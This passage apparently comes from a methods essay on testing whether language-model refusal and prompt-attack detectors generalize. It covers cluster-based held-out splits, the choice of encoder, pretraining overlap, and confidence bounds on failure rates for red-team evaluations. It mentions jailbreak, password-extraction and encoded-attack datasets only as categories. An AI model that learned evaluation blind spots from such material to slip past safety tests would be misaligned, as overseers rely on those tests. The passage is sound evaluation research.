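Removing only the most obvious overlaps hardly changed the correlation, because the language model's pairs covered only 12% of the dataset and left most objects ungrouped. Clustering put every object in a group, which removed most of the dependence on category and lowered the score by about five points. Holding out whole categories lowered the score by almost eight more points and reduced the correlation only slightly further.

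Fircă and colleagues also had to drop 66 of the 277 attributes because they could not split their examples properly. Some attributes occurred in only one category, so splitting by category would have left one side with no positive examples. Similarly, password extraction in Fomin's collection of safety data comes mainly from Mosscap, so leaving out that dataset removes most examples of the concept along with any shortcut.

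One safeguard is to put a small, varied sample of the withheld region back into training and test on the rest. If performance recovers with very few examples, the model probably lacked coverage of that region. The recovery could also come from a new shortcut, as may have happened with Akhi's encoded attacks, so the test needs harmless examples from the same region.

### Dependence on the encoder

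The representation used for clustering determines which examples count as similar. A general-purpose embedding model might group prompts by topic, while the detector under test relies on sentence structure. Splitting by topic would then leave the same sentence structures in both the training and test sets, and the detector could still use its shortcut. Clustering with the detector's own representation reduces this risk, but it may make the split especially hard for that detector and less fair for comparing it with others. Making splits with two or three unrelated models would show how much the result depends on the choice of representation.

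Which part of the input the developer clusters also matters. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) tests programs that look for security flaws in code. Clustering whole functions would mostly have grouped code by project and programming style, so the researchers clustered only the lines that programmers changed to fix each flaw. One of their five test groups contains flaws whose type appears in the training data but whose repair pattern does not.

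With a refusal dataset of matched pairs, a developer could similarly subtract the activations for each harmless prompt from those for its harmful counterpart and cluster the differences. Much of the topic and layout would cancel out, so the clusters would depend more on the kind of harm.

### What pretraining has already seen

A split controls only the data that the developer divides. Pretraining data usually includes text about fraud, weapons and jailbreaks, so a category missing from a language model's safety training is not new to the model. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier work showing that researchers overestimate generalization when they treat expressions as unknown only because the fine-tuning data lacks them.

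Developers want a model to use some of its pretraining knowledge, such as what it learned about fraud, to recognize requests it should refuse. But pretraining may also have taught the model what benchmark prompts look like, and no split of the fine-tuning data can remove that knowledge. Prompts written after pretraining avoid exact copies of the training text, though their style may still be familiar. Developers can at least state which stage of training the examples were held out from and compare results before and after safety training.

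### Wording the claim

According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a test supports conclusions about deployment only if it has enough prompts, the prompts represent deployment, and success extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. A latent-feature split mainly provides evidence about the third requirement.

The test set needs enough harmful prompts to show that failures are rare. Suppose a model refuses all 30 harmful prompts in clusters A and B. If the prompts were independent draws, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the model complies with at most 9.5% of such prompts, since 0.905<sup>30</sup> is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 harmful prompts without a failure. If the test set is 10% of the dataset and 30% of its prompts are harmful, the full dataset would need about 10,000 prompts.

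Holding out whole clusters makes a test more demanding, but each prompt provides less information because results within a cluster are correlated. Even 9.5% is therefore too optimistic. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average cluster size and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. A and B contain 15 harmful prompts on average. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.4, so the 30 prompts provide about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones.

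A difficult test is good evidence only if sound models pass it more often than unsound ones. The paper makes this argument about attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, but it also applies to splits. Suppose models that have learned the concept pass a split 90% of the time and models that rely on a shortcut pass it 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has learned the concept by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If models that have learned the concept pass only 15% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.15/0.1, or 1.5. Developers could estimate these rates by training some models on data with a planted shortcut and others on data without it, then testing both groups on the split.

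The test prompts must also represent the prompts the model will receive in deployment. Without an assumption linking the two, even a perfect score puts no limit on the rate of harm in deployment, because the failures could all occur on kinds of prompts that the test barely covers. A latent-feature split only rearranges an existing dataset, so it cannot test anything the dataset leaves out.

Some recent papers word their claims carefully. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) fits and tests on different prompts from the same benchmarks and describes the result as "within-suite generalization". *NeuroArmor* (2026) reports removing duplicates and splitting its data by row, but does not claim to have ruled out all overlap in meaning.

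In the invented example, a developer could report that the model refused all 30 harmful prompts from two clusters withheld from safety training, give its rate of wrongful refusals on the 70 benign ones, and name the model that defined the clusters. The report should also include the score on a random split and an upper limit on the failure rate, adjusted for clustering. These results would support the claim that refusal extended to the withheld clusters in this dataset. To claim that the model refuses new kinds of harm, the developer would need evidence that the clusters contain such harms. A claim about users would require a sample of what users send.

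If the model fails, the developer can say that it is unreliable in those regions after this training. To blame the failure on a shortcut, the developer would also need a test that changes only the suspected cue.
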